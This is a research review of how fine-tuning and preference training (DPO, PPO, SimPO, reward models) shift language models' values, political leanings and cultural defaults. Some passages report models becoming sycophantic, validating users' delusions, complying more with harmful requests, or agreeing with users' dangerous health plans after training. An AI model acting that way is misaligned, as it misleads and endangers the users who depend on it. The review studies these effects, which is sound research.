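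Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies a stance the model already leans towards but moves the model only partway towards one it doesn't. Qwen 3 4B fits their conclusion, as its support rose about twice as much as its opposition. Equal multiplication of the odds could produce this pattern, because multiplying the odds of a stance by ten raises its probability from 40 to 87 per cent, but from 2 to only 17 per cent. Llama 3 3B doesn't fit their conclusion. Its opposition rose slightly more than its support, perhaps because support had less room to grow.

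SimPO moved both models towards support but not towards opposition. When the opposing responses were the chosen ones, some supportive answers became neutral instead of opposing. On gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights, for example, Llama 3 3B's support fell by 0.15 and its neutral share rose by 0.16. Changing the margin $\gamma$ had little effect on the size of the drift.

PPO barely moved either model, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the penalty for leaving the SFT model. But in models that started from Alpaca, PPO raised opposition by an average of 0.36 when the opposing responses were the chosen ones, more than DPO did (0.27). The penalty was the same in both cases, so it can't fully explain the difference. A likelier reason is that the WildChat models answered neutrally so often that PPO had few opposing answers to reward, while the Alpaca models took sides and so produced more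 of them. This evidence comes from only one model, however, and it isn't clear which. The appendix prints identical magnitudes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B, which must be a copying error.

Some of DPO's lead over PPO and SimPO may come from its learning rate, which was 20 times theirs. Each method's learning rate follows common practice for that method.

### Pairs that cancel out

Even a large value gap does not move a model if half the pairs favour one side and half favour the other. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* tests this with American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. The researchers built 11 training sets, raising one group's share of the examples from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10.

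In one experiment, SFT gave eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings, and each copy was then trained again. A second round of SFT could bring any of them back to an even split, as long as the new data was roughly even (between 40 and 60 per cent). DPO on evenly split data left each copy close to the leaning it already had. To neutralise a strong leaning, DPO needed data with a clear majority for the other side. DPO and the other methods all exaggerated lopsided data. On questions that the training covered, the models sided with the majority group more often than the training examples did.

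The first stage also left a mark that the final leaning doesn't show. The researchers took models that ended up favouring Democratic answers and added an instruction to pick the Republican answer instead. The instruction flipped 39 per cent of the Democratic answers in models whose first round of training had been politically neutral, but only 14 per cent in models that had leaned Democratic from the start. (These figures are for models with two stages of training. The difference was larger with three.)

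Ordinary preference data seems to cancel out in much the same way. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, combined UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and two similar datasets and had a Mistral model list the values that each response expresses. In 66,509 pairs, only one response expresses empathy, and that response is the chosen one in 31,157 pairs and the rejected one in 35,352. For 13 of the 15 values they studied, when only one response expresses the value, it is chosen 45 to 52 per cent of the time. The exceptions are deception and violence, where the response expressing the value is chosen only 38 and 36 per cent of the time.

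This adds to the explanation in *Value Drifts*, because the distance that Bhatia and colleagues measured has no sign. It can't distinguish a dataset where the two responses in each pair express similar values from one where they differ, but in directions that cancel out across the dataset. Neither would change a model's values. The even split in Arora and colleagues' counts may partly reflect errors by the Mistral model, since random mistakes would pull the split for every value towards 50 per cent. Human annotators confirmed the target value in 77 per cent of the examples they checked, but in only 38 per cent of those for empathy.

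### Training on one value at a time

Arora and colleagues then removed the cancellation. For each of the 15 values, they kept the pairs in which exactly one response expresses it and swapped the labels where necessary so that this response was always the chosen one. The resulting subsets range from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy. They trained eight models on each subset with DPO, had them write on 212 political issues, and counted how often the target value appeared. They also tried using a system prompt (a standing instruction) to tell the model to express the value.

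| Share of texts expressing the target value | No intervention | System prompt | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three base models | 1.4–1.9% | 1.2–1.9% | 5.4–10.5% | 18.7–27.4% |
| Five models already tuned to follow instructions | 2.7–3.0% | 16.2–53.8% | 3.9–4.5% | 21.5–56.4% |

In the models already tuned, DPO alone added only one or two percentage points, even though every pair now pushed in the same direction. This is far less than DPO achieved with Bhatia and colleagues' synthetic pairs. The two responses in each synthetic pair took explicitly opposite sides on the test's topics, while the pairs here come from ordinary conversations in which one response happens to be, for example, more curious. Arora and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters.

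Some values were much easier to teach than others. With both the prompt and DPO, justice appeared in about half of the texts after training on 3,590 pairs, but curiosity appeared in only 14 per cent after training on 15,758. Justice is more relevant to political issues than curiosity is, so the choice of test probably matters here as much as the data.

Under the DPO formula, a smaller $\beta$ lets a model move further from its starting point, and Arora and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Averaged over all eight models, honesty appeared in 59 per cent of texts with $\beta = 0.01$ and in 16 per cent with $\beta = 0.9$. Lower values of $\beta$ produced more of the target value in 13 of the 15 cases, and the exceptions were again deception and violence. Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller $\beta$ in DPO keeps a model closer to its starting point, which contradicts both the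 formula and their own description of PPO.

Models trained on one value often expressed related ones. Those trained and prompted for creativity often expressed innovation, those for honesty expressed respect and transparency, and those for justice expressed fairness and equality. Arora and colleagues also report that training for some values led models to express the opposite values. The clearest case is deception. When models that had already been tuned were trained for it, the values they expressed most were transparency and accountability. The training probably didn't cause this, since respect, understanding and transparency were among the most common values expressed for most of the 15 values. The training may have failed, leaving these models to respond as they usually do.

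Arora and colleagues ran a benchmark of human-like behaviour in conversation. As a side effect of training for each of the 15 values, the models showed more empathy and more often affirmed the user's opinions and feelings as legitimate. This happened even with open-mindedness, justice and personalisation, which aren't about comforting anyone. The abstract describes the models as more sycophantic, but the evidence doesn't fully support this because the benchmark doesn't directly test whether a model agrees with false claims.

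Models also refused harmful requests more often after training for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy, and less often after training for deception or violence. Training for creativity lowered refusals the most.

These side effects were measured by comparing models that had both the training and the system prompt with models that had neither. In the tuned models, the target value appeared mostly because of the prompt, which may also have caused much of the extra validation. A control run on randomly selected pairs would also have shown how much DPO on this kind of data raises validation in general.

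### Olmo 3 after each stage

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* studies a real training pipeline instead of a constructed one. It uses the test that sets pairs of values against each other to rank the values of Olmo 3 7B after each of five stages: pretraining, SFT on reasoning examples, SFT on ordinary instructions, DPO, and reinforcement learning.

The ranking changed most during instruction SFT and DPO. It changed less during the reasoning stage and least during reinforcement learning, probably because Olmo's reinforcement learning rewards only answers that a program can verify.

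The two large changes, from instruction SFT and DPO, went in opposite directions. The base model ranked safety-related values low, as expected of a model that simply continues any text it receives. Instruction SFT, which includes datasets of refusals, raised values such as "age and developmental appropriateness" and "trauma responsiveness". DPO then lowered them again and raised values such as "goal orientation", "luxury" and "sexual freedom and pleasure". During DPO, the model also learned to validate users' delusions. The final model gave safety fairly low priority. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, independently found that Olmo's DPO data made models comply more with harmful requests.

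Olmo 3's curated preference dataset partly undid what supervised fine-tuning had taught the model. This seems unintended, since about 10 per cent of the preference prompts came from safety datasets.

### Refusal in the value ranking

Dozens of values rise and fall together, which suggests a common cause, possibly how often the model refuses. In the original test, the response that most favours a value is often a refusal. For example, a model that declines to reproduce a copyrighted text gets the highest score for "intellectual property rights". If DPO makes a model refuse less, its scores for "intellectual property rights", "age and developmental appropriateness" and many similar values all fall, even if it gives those values the same weight as before in the requests it does answer.

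To measure this, the study gives each value a refusal score, the fraction of its top-rated example responses that are refusals. It then compares these scores with the value rankings of the twelve commercial models from the original test. Values with high refusal scores ranked high in Claude models and low in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Much of the apparent difference in character between these models may therefore be a difference in how readily they refuse.

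The researchers then rebuilt the test with new requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was willing to answer and new example responses that contained no refusals. Values with high refusal scores in the old test still moved together in the new one, though less strongly, which suggests that refusal was not the whole explanation. Some broader tendency towards caution seems to change along with refusal, and it shows in how a model answers as well as in whether it answers.

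One broad shift from caution towards compliance could account for much of Olmo's trajectory, so the hundreds of changes in its priorities should not be read as separate.

### Why the two studies disagree

Bhatia and colleagues studied political stances. A model can become much more compliant without changing its stance on the death penalty. The value ranking is also more sensitive by design, and many small changes can add up to a large reordering.

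HH-RLHF is the closest thing to a shared dataset. Bhatia and colleagues found that it left stances stable. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports that DPO on HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs and on its harmlessness pairs each changed the values of Olmo 3 7B after SFT. The choice of test may explain the difference, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two studies also used different models and different portions of the data.

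The findings may partly agree. V-PRISM counts refusals as neutral, so the neutral share should fall if preference training makes models less inclined to refuse. That share fell with UltraFeedback in all nine combinations of method and topic. Counting refusals separately would show whether this is the same change seen in Olmo's ranking.

How developers made the pairs probably matters too. Part of Olmo 3's preference data pairs a large model's responses with a very small one's, so any consistent difference between the two pushes training in the same direction thousands of times. In HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, most values are about equally common in the chosen and rejected responses. In an experiment that supports this explanation, researchers trained Olmo's SFT model on 16,000 of the original DPO pairs and, separately, on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. Training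 on the swapped pairs raised the values associated with refusal, which implies that the original labels favoured compliance on balance.

The swapped pairs also moved the model further than the originals, although the value gap was identical. It was apparently easier to make a cautious model more cautious than to reverse its caution. Bhatia and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Qwen 3 4B.

DPO on the harmlessness pairs made Olmo less safe, even though the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones. According to the study, this happened because even the chosen responses were much less safe than what the model would have written itself. DPO compares only the two responses in each pair, so it can reward a response that is better than the rejected one but worse than what the model would normally write. To predict what a preference dataset will do, developers therefore need to compare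 the chosen responses with the model's current answers as well as with the rejected ones.

Running V-PRISM on Olmo 3's checkpoints would distinguish between these explanations. If Olmo 3's political stances barely changed during DPO, the two studies measured different things, but if they changed a lot, the studies' results differ because of the data or the starting model.

### What the reward model brings with it

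PPO depends on a reward model, and developers build reward models from language models that already have leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave the models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every token in the vocabulary. In an earlier study, a Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer trained both on the same preference data.

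Across 54 versions of the prompt, Llama-based models ranked words about agency (individual achievement and ability) relatively higher, while Gemma-based models did the same for words about communion (relationships with others). The effect was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, or a little under half a standard deviation. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the pretrained Llama and Gemma models assigned to these words, before any preference training.

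To see whether preference data could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then persisted. With a second dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. The gap shrank with more data, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring the two models close together. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another team still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team had used a training method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too.

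One-word answers are a narrow test, and a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" may have little effect on an answer about mortgages. But the result is consistent with how reward models learn from preference pairs. If the chosen and rejected responses don't differ consistently in agency or communion, a reward model learns little about either and keeps the leaning it started with. PPO then passes that leaning to the language model through the reward scores. Two companies that train on the same 60,000 pairs, one starting from Llama and the other from Gemma, could therefore end up rewarding somewhat different values.

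## Political leaning learned from partisan text, economics answers and workplace policies

Researchers first shifted models' politics with openly partisan text. In 2023, Feng, Park and colleagues trained language models further on left-leaning and right-leaning corpora. The models' positions on the Political Compass Test tended to follow the corpora, though most of the shifts were small. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make two models, LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT. LeftWingGPT was trained on magazines such as *The Atlantic* and books by writers such as Joseph Stiglitz, and RightWingGPT on *National Review* and writers such as Thomas Sowell. Both datasets also included answers to political questions that Rozado had GPT-3.5 write from the desired side. RightWingGPT moved to the right on all four political tests, which is unsurprising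 because its training data contained arguments for the positions that the tests cover.

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models trained on popular datasets meant to teach truthfulness tended to lean left. Existing open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further.

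### Two hundred economics answers

The most detailed study of such side effects is *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026). The researchers prepared a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 economics questions. They fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, with four passes through the data.

One question is what determines the optimal tax base. The right-leaning answer is that taxes on capital and profits are particularly damaging to investment, and that tax bases should be narrow and rates low. The left-leaning answer is that capital income is concentrated among the rich and should be taxed more fully. Both are in dry academic prose and make claims an economist could defend. The data passed moderation checks, and the researchers used keyword filters and manual review to exclude other subjects.

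GPT-4.1 scored the models' answers in ten categories of question outside economics from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift is the average score after training minus the average before. On criminal justice, training on the right-leaning answers shifted the score by −0.32 and training on the left-leaning ones by +0.20. The shifts were −0.25 and +0.17 on the environment, and −0.13 and +0.20 on cultural taste. Scores in all ten categories moved significantly in the expected direction in both models, while answers to 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills barely moved. Accuracy on a test of school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original.

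The training also affected GPT-4.1's answers to questions that offered a choice between turning left and turning right. It chose right 44.5 per cent of the time before training, 49.0 per cent after training on the right-leaning answers and 36.1 per cent after training on the left-leaning ones. Choices between east and west didn't change. This looks more like an association between words than a change in political views, and the same kind of association could explain some of the shifts on other everyday questions.

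Using GPT-4.1 to judge its own fine-tuned copies is a weakness, so Graham and colleagues repeated the test without a judge by rewriting 159 questions as a choice between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option. The model picked the left-leaning option 23 per cent of the time after training on right-leaning answers, 60 per cent after balanced answers and 84 per cent after left-leaning answers.

They also used OpinionsQA, a set of 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys, to measure how closely the model's answers match those of different groups of people. A model's partisan score is its closeness to Democrats minus its closeness to Republicans. The score was +0.047 for the original model, +0.008 after fine-tuning on the right-leaning answers and +0.072 after fine-tuning on the left-leaning ones. The right-leaning answers brought the model closer to Republicans without taking it further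 from Democrats. The left-leaning answers took it further from both parties, but mostly from Republicans, which raised its score without making it more like Democratic voters.

The survey results also suggest a narrower shift than the judged answers do. The partisan scores of the left-trained and right-trained models differed by 0.24 on one set of questions about guns and by 0.14 on economic inequality. On race, automation and trust in science, they differed by 0.01 or less.

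Graham and colleagues trained one model per dataset, so their confidence intervals account for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs. This matters little for the direction of the main result, which held in several rewritten versions of the data, but it makes small differences between datasets less reliable.

### The balanced answers also moved the model

The balanced answers serve as a control, and fine-tuning on them shifted GPT-4.1 slightly to the right. The table gives the average shift over the ten categories. The second row is for the same answers rewritten in a chatbot's usual friendly tone, and the third is for a smaller set of 62 questions about business and finance.

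| Training answers | Right-leaning | Balanced | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, academic tone | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.19 |
| Economics, chatbot tone | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.16 |
| Business and finance | −0.13 | −0.01 | +0.15 |

The right-leaning and left-leaning academic answers had almost equal effects relative to the original model, but relative to the balanced control, they moved the model roughly 0.15 to the right and 0.25 to the left. Friendlier wording of the same arguments reduced the rightward shift by more than a third.

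On economics questions that Graham and colleagues held back from training, GPT-4.1 scored 0.54 before fine-tuning and 0.50 after fine-tuning on balanced answers. They conclude that balanced economics still has right-leaning implications. A simpler explanation is that the balanced answers taught the model to weigh both sides, which looks like a move to the right because GPT-4.1 started slightly left of the midpoint.

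They repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and the results support this explanation. Gemma started left of the 0.5 midpoint in every political category, and training on the balanced answers moved it towards the midpoint in all of them without crossing it. Training on WildChat similarly shifted Bhatia and colleagues' models from support or opposition to neutral answers.

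In Gemma, the balanced answers moved the judged score further right (−0.06) than the right-leaning answers did (−0.04), so subtracting the control would give the right-leaning data a small leftward effect. When Gemma had to choose between two options, the results were in the expected order. It chose the left-leaning option 39 per cent of the time before training, 21 per cent after the right-leaning answers, 32 per cent after the balanced ones and 46 per cent after the left-leaning ones. A judge can give a balanced answer and a mildly right-leaning one similar scores for different reasons, and a forced choice separates them better.

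### Examples in a prompt compared with training

To find out how much of the shift requires training, Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples into GPT-4.1's system prompt and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics. On economics, this reproduced most of the effect of fine-tuning.

Outside economics, left-leaning examples shifted the ten categories by an average of 0.15, nearly three-quarters of the shift from fine-tuning. Right-leaning examples shifted them by only −0.01, compared with −0.21 for fine-tuning, and moved answers on criminal justice slightly to the left. Graham and colleagues recommend this kind of prompt as a way to preview, with little compute, the direction in which fine-tuning will move a model. Their economics results support that for the left-leaning data but not for the right-leaning data, where the preview would have led a developer to expect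 almost no change.

### Business advice, workplace policies and musical taste

Few companies would fine-tune a model on 200 academic arguments for lower taxes, but many might use answers about pricing, revenue forecasts and investment portfolios. The business and finance answers in the table still had roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the effect of the academic ones. They also provide the study's cleanest comparison. The balanced business answers hardly changed the model's political leaning, so nearly all of the shift comes from the slant of the answers.

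Fine-tuning on only 50 questions and answers about workplace policy moved GPT-4.1 to the left about 90 per cent as far as the left-leaning economics answers did. The slant in this data is easy to see in the printed examples, although Graham and colleagues describe it as incidental to the task and a human resources department might well want such answers. When the question is about requiring staff to return to the office, the answer is that such rules fall hardest on carers and disabled employees and tend to be about control. When the question is why women leave the company at higher rates, the answer is that the pattern is a systemic problem. There was no balanced version of the workplace data, so the measured shift includes any effect that fine-tuning on workplace questions has regardless of slant.

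Datasets about musical taste also shifted the model's political leaning. One has 100 short answers from someone who prefers country music to hip-hop and wants children to hear songs whose lyrics "aren't filthy". It shifted the ten categories by an average of −0.22, slightly more than the right-leaning economics answers did. Another dataset expresses a snobbish love of classical music. Its average effect was only −0.03, but it shifted the model left on the environment and right on personal relationships, which a single left-right score would miss.

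Some of the models also gave extreme answers to open questions. Graham and colleagues asked eight questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?" and sampled 20 answers to each. A judge labelled none of the answers from the original model, the balanced economics models or the workplace model extreme. The rate was 28 per cent for the model trained on right-leaning academic answers and 51 per cent for the one trained on country-music answers. It was only 2 per cent when the right-leaning economics answers were written in a chatbot's tone, so the academic style seems to account for much of the effect. The models may have learned to imitate a kind of speaker as well as the arguments.

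Prompts that push for an extreme answer are less informative. On 85 prompts that probe for hard-right views, the average extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 after fine-tuning on either the right-leaning or the balanced economics answers. The increase therefore probably reflects a greater tendency to go along with the prompt.

### Wellness language and false health beliefs

Graham and colleagues then tried an axis from science to pseudoscience. They answered 100 food safety questions in three ways: in a scientific style, with the same accurate content in the style of a wellness magazine, and with outright pseudoscience. The judge scored the models' later answers from 0 (rigorous) to 1 (credulous).

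The accurate wellness answers raised the score by 0.49 on health and by 0.55 on architecture and design. But they also raised it by 0.27 on hobbies and games, where scores had barely moved in the political experiments, and the scientific answers lowered it by the same amount. The judge's scores evidently depended partly on tone, so much of the apparent credulity may reflect writing style.

A more practical test used 40 prompts in which users described dangerous beliefs or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy. Scores ran from 0 for full agreement with the user to 1 for full disagreement. The original model scored 0.74, and the model trained on pseudoscience scored 0.10. That model had learned false claims directly and had also become worse at mathematics. Training on the accurate wellness answers lowered the score to 0.58, and training on 50 examples of sales advice for food supplements, all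 consistent with the research evidence on doses, lowered it to 0.59.

However, the right-leaning business answers lowered it to 0.51, further than either, and the balanced business answers lowered it to 0.67. Neither dataset deals with health, so wellness language can't be the only cause of this failure. Training on short, confident advice to a customer may also contribute.

### A politician's style and a list of sports teams

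Another experiment with GPT-4.1 removed the political arguments and kept only a politician's style. A researcher had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-4o-mini then labelled almost all of the rewrites politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. The researcher fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 on the rewrites, one on Wallace's own words as a control, and one on an even mixture of the two.

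Training on the rewritten text made GPT-4.1 significantly more authoritarian on the Political Compass Test, and training on the mixture had a smaller effect in the same direction. The subject matter can't explain this, because Wallace's argument is the same in both versions. The test leaves some doubt about the result, since a model that always picks the same option can score well inside the authoritarian range, and training on emphatic tweets might make a model answer more emphatically. But the model's written explanations for its choices also changed, which suggests that a new habit of picking certain options doesn't fully explain the shift.

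Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one on "coastal" sports team preferences and one on "southern" ones, and expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Instead, the two models gave similar answers to most of the nine questions fixed in advance, and neither showed a clear political leaning overall. Both had changed, though, and occasionally gave radical answers.

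Graham and colleagues cite this study as evidence that sports preferences shift political beliefs. It does show a shift, but the shift doesn't match the politics people associate with the teams' regions. Liking a team indicates very little about a person's attitudes, whereas the country-music answers included remarks about "real" songs and decent lyrics. The studies used different models, and nine questions is a small test, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

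### Political text moved scores no further than neutral text

In control runs by Kamal and colleagues, training on neutral data also moved Political Compass scores, which is the strongest evidence against a special role for political content. Their full results cover 2,693 tests completed by four models. The table shows how Llama 3's answers changed after training on each of the eight datasets.

| Task | Neutral data | Answers changed | Changes to the left | Political data | Answers changed | Changes to the left |
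|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews | 37% | 65% | News articles | 44% | 46% |
| Answering questions | Mathematics | 48% | 47% | Canadian political questions | 46% | 73% |
| Conversation | General chat | 51% | 28% | Voters' political chats | 42% | 74% |
| Summarising | Scientific papers | 29% | 62% | Political news | 38% | 55% |

Training on mathematics changed almost half of Llama 3's answers to political questions. Political data changed more answers than neutral data in two of the four tasks and fewer in the other two. Kamal and colleagues conclude that the political content of fine-tuning data does not affect the outcome. They found the same pattern on the 8 Values test.

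The detailed results support a narrower conclusion, because political and neutral data moved the score by practically the same amount on average. Across the 15 listed combinations of model and task, political data moved it by an average of 1.0 points on the social axis and 1.2 on the economic axis, while neutral data moved it by 0.8 and 1.3.

But in 25 of 30 direct comparisons, the model trained on political data had a significantly different political position from the one trained on neutral data for the same task. The average gap was about 1.4 points, larger than either group's average distance from the original models. For example, training one copy of Llama 3 on political chats and another on general chat moved them in opposite directions on the social axis, leaving them 2.25 points apart.

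Those gaps should not be attributed to politics, however, because models trained on different neutral datasets differ just as much. On the economic axis, the copy of Mistral trained on film reviews and the one trained on scientific papers scored 3.9 points apart, a wider gap than between any political dataset and its neutral counterpart. The choice of dataset had a large effect on the score, but whether the dataset was political explains little of that effect.

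### Why the two studies disagree about political content

The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. Kamal and colleagues mainly counted how often training produced a significant shift from the original model. The same count would also show no difference between the balanced and right-leaning answers in the academic economics data, because each set moved GPT-4.1 significantly in all ten categories. Seeing the effect of the slant requires comparing the size and direction of the shifts, or comparing a left-leaning dataset with a right-leaning one.

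The political datasets were also mixed. The news articles came from left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist outlets, and the task was to classify each article's leaning. Training on this task rewards a model for recognising a position, which it can do without adopting it. By contrast, Graham and colleagues' 200 economics answers all took the same side. When they added 200 ordinary questions about programming, productivity and similar subjects, the average shift fell by half or more, even though none of the new material took the other side. Opposing arguments in the data would give even less reason to expect a consistent shift.

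One of Kamal and colleagues' datasets has a known political direction. Its chats between American voters and language models had reduced the voters' support for the right. After Llama 3 was trained on these chats, 74 per cent of its changed answers had moved left, the highest share for any of the eight datasets. A lopsided dataset would be expected to produce this result, although the evidence comes from only one model and one dataset.

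Mixed data can explain the small effect of political text, but not the large effects of mathematics and film reviews. A likelier cause is the way political leaning was measured. Faulborn and colleagues point out that there is little documentation of how the Political Compass Test's statements were developed or tested, that some are loaded, and that others, such as one about astrology, are irrelevant to politics. They also found that the test exaggerates the leaning of some models, including GPT-3.5. The 8 Values test also relies on fixed options, so agreement between the two tests does little to rule out a problem with that format.

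Graham and colleagues' own results include an example of that problem. Training Gemma on pseudoscience about food safety barely changed the judged score for its free answers to political questions (+0.01), but when the model had to choose between two options, its share of left-leaning choices fell from 39 to 27 per cent.

Tests with fixed options still detect a strong slant, as the 23, 60 and 84 per cent in GPT-4.1 show. But they also detect changes that have little to do with politics, especially in small models. Kamal and colleagues used compressed models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and after fine-tuning some of these replied to a statement with unrelated text. The researchers discarded any test in which this happened, but the same damage could have affected the remaining answers.

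A direct test would use the news dataset's existing labels. Researchers could train one copy of each model on the left-leaning articles and another on the right-leaning ones, with a task such as summarising, then score both copies' political leaning using free answers and fixed options. If the two copies' leanings still didn't differ, the economics results would look like a special case.

### Political content in open training data

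The open corpora that developers use to train general-purpose models contain both left-leaning and right-leaning text, but more of it leans left. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from six datasets and had two language models classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The four pretraining datasets had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In Olmo 3's post-training data, the ratio was 6.3 to 1 for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 4.5 to 1 for preference training.

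Those last two ratios describe a small amount of text, since only 2.3 per cent of the SFT documents leaned left and 0.4 per cent leaned right. In a check on news articles, the classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, so the true imbalance may be larger.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the stances in the data with the stances of the models. For eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, they calculated

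$$S = \frac{\text{supporting} - \text{opposing}}{\text{supporting} + \text{opposing}}$$

from the documents that took a side. They measured the models with 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, using 72 wordings of each statement and 30 answers per wording. Across the eight issues, the correlation between data and model was 0.96 for Olmo 3 after SFT and 0.93 after direct preference optimization (DPO).

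Despite these high correlations, the fine-tuning data may not have caused the stances. The base version of Olmo 3 already had correlations of 0.91 and 0.92 with its two pretraining datasets, and it leaned in the same direction as the later versions. A model that learned its stances in pretraining and kept them would match the fine-tuning data almost as well, because the pretraining and fine-tuning data favoured the same policies on all eight issues.

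The datasets are so alike that a model would probably correlate with data it wasn't trained on. The stances in the four pretraining datasets have an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, even though the researchers chose model families whose training data didn't overlap. Each correlation between data and model is also based on only eight points. A stricter test would compare every model with every dataset to see whether each model correlates most strongly with its own training data. Even if it did, that would be weaker evidence than a data ablation, such as repeating Olmo 3's SFT without the political documents.

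Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations do not establish causation. Their measurements do help show whether Olmo 3's political stances also changed when DPO reordered its values. On these eight issues, the stances kept the same direction at every stage and differed only in strength. DPO could therefore change how Olmo 3 weighed caution against compliance without reversing its political stances.

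### The shift isn't proportional to the lean of the data

Even when a dataset shifts a model's political leaning, the dataset's average lean may be a poor guide to where the model ends up. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) studied models that train on text written by earlier models. They divided tweets by American senators into left-wing and right-wing groups and made five datasets, in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the tweets came from the left-wing group. They trained a small base model on one of these datasets, used it to generate new tweets, and pooled those with more of the senators' tweets. They then trained a fresh model on a sample from the pool, repeating the cycle for 20 generations.

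Strongly left-wing or right-wing data produced final tweets that were less extreme than the originals. Moderately left-wing data produced tweets further left than the originals, and moderately right-wing data produced tweets that leaned left. Over the generations, the share of neutral tweets rose and the shares at both extremes fell.

One simple rule could produce all of these outcomes. To use invented numbers, suppose that political lean runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and that a model's final lean is half the lean of its fine-tuning data, shifted left by a constant 0.2.

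| Lean of the data | Final lean | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −0.7 | Weaker |
| −0.2 | −0.3 | Stronger |
| +0.2 | −0.1 | Reversed |
| +1.0 | +0.3 | Weaker |

The pull would reflect the base models' existing leaning. It would accumulate in this experiment because each generation starts from a fresh base model and passes its tweets on to the next. A single round of fine-tuning should show less of it. The models here also had fewer than two billion parameters.

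Graham and colleagues' experiment with mixed data suggests the same after only one round, in GPT-4.1, a much larger model. When they mixed in the 200 ordinary questions, the left-leaning economics answers kept about half of their effect and still shifted all ten categories. The right-leaning answers kept about a tenth of theirs and shifted only two categories, the environment and science. Both mixtures contained the same proportion of slanted answers, but the model had started slightly to the left.

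## How survey answers, language and choice of annotators change cultural defaults

A cultural default is the set of norms, places and opinions that a model assumes when the user names none. It includes manners, family duties and ideas about which holidays are ordinary, as well as political opinions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes only "I'm struggling with a loss." The model assumes a religious reader if it wishes the user strength through faith, or a secular one if it says only that healing takes time.

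### Comparing a model with a national survey

Researchers usually compare a model's cultural defaults with responses to the World Values Survey (WVS), which has asked people in more than 90 countries about topics such as religion, family, trust and politics since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found two main axes in its results. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy.

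To compare a model with a country, a researcher asks the model a survey question many times and sets the shares of its answers beside the shares among people there. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, use the normalised Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. For a question with $N$ ordered options, it is

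$$\hat W_1 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|F_{model}(k) - F_{people}(k)\right|$$

where $F(k)$ is the share of answers at option $k$ or below. The distance runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite ends of the scale). Suppose the question is how important religion is in your life.

| Answer (invented data) | People | Model | Running total, people | Running total, model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
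| 1. Very important | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2. Rather important | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3. Not very important | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 4. Not at all important | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The differences sum to 0.70, and dividing by 3 gives a distance of 0.23. A model that always answered "rather important" would match the people's average of 2.0, but its distance would be 0.27 and it would show none of the disagreement within the country. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) therefore also reports a spread ratio, the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers. A ratio of 1 means the two spreads are equal, and 0 means the model always gives the same answer.

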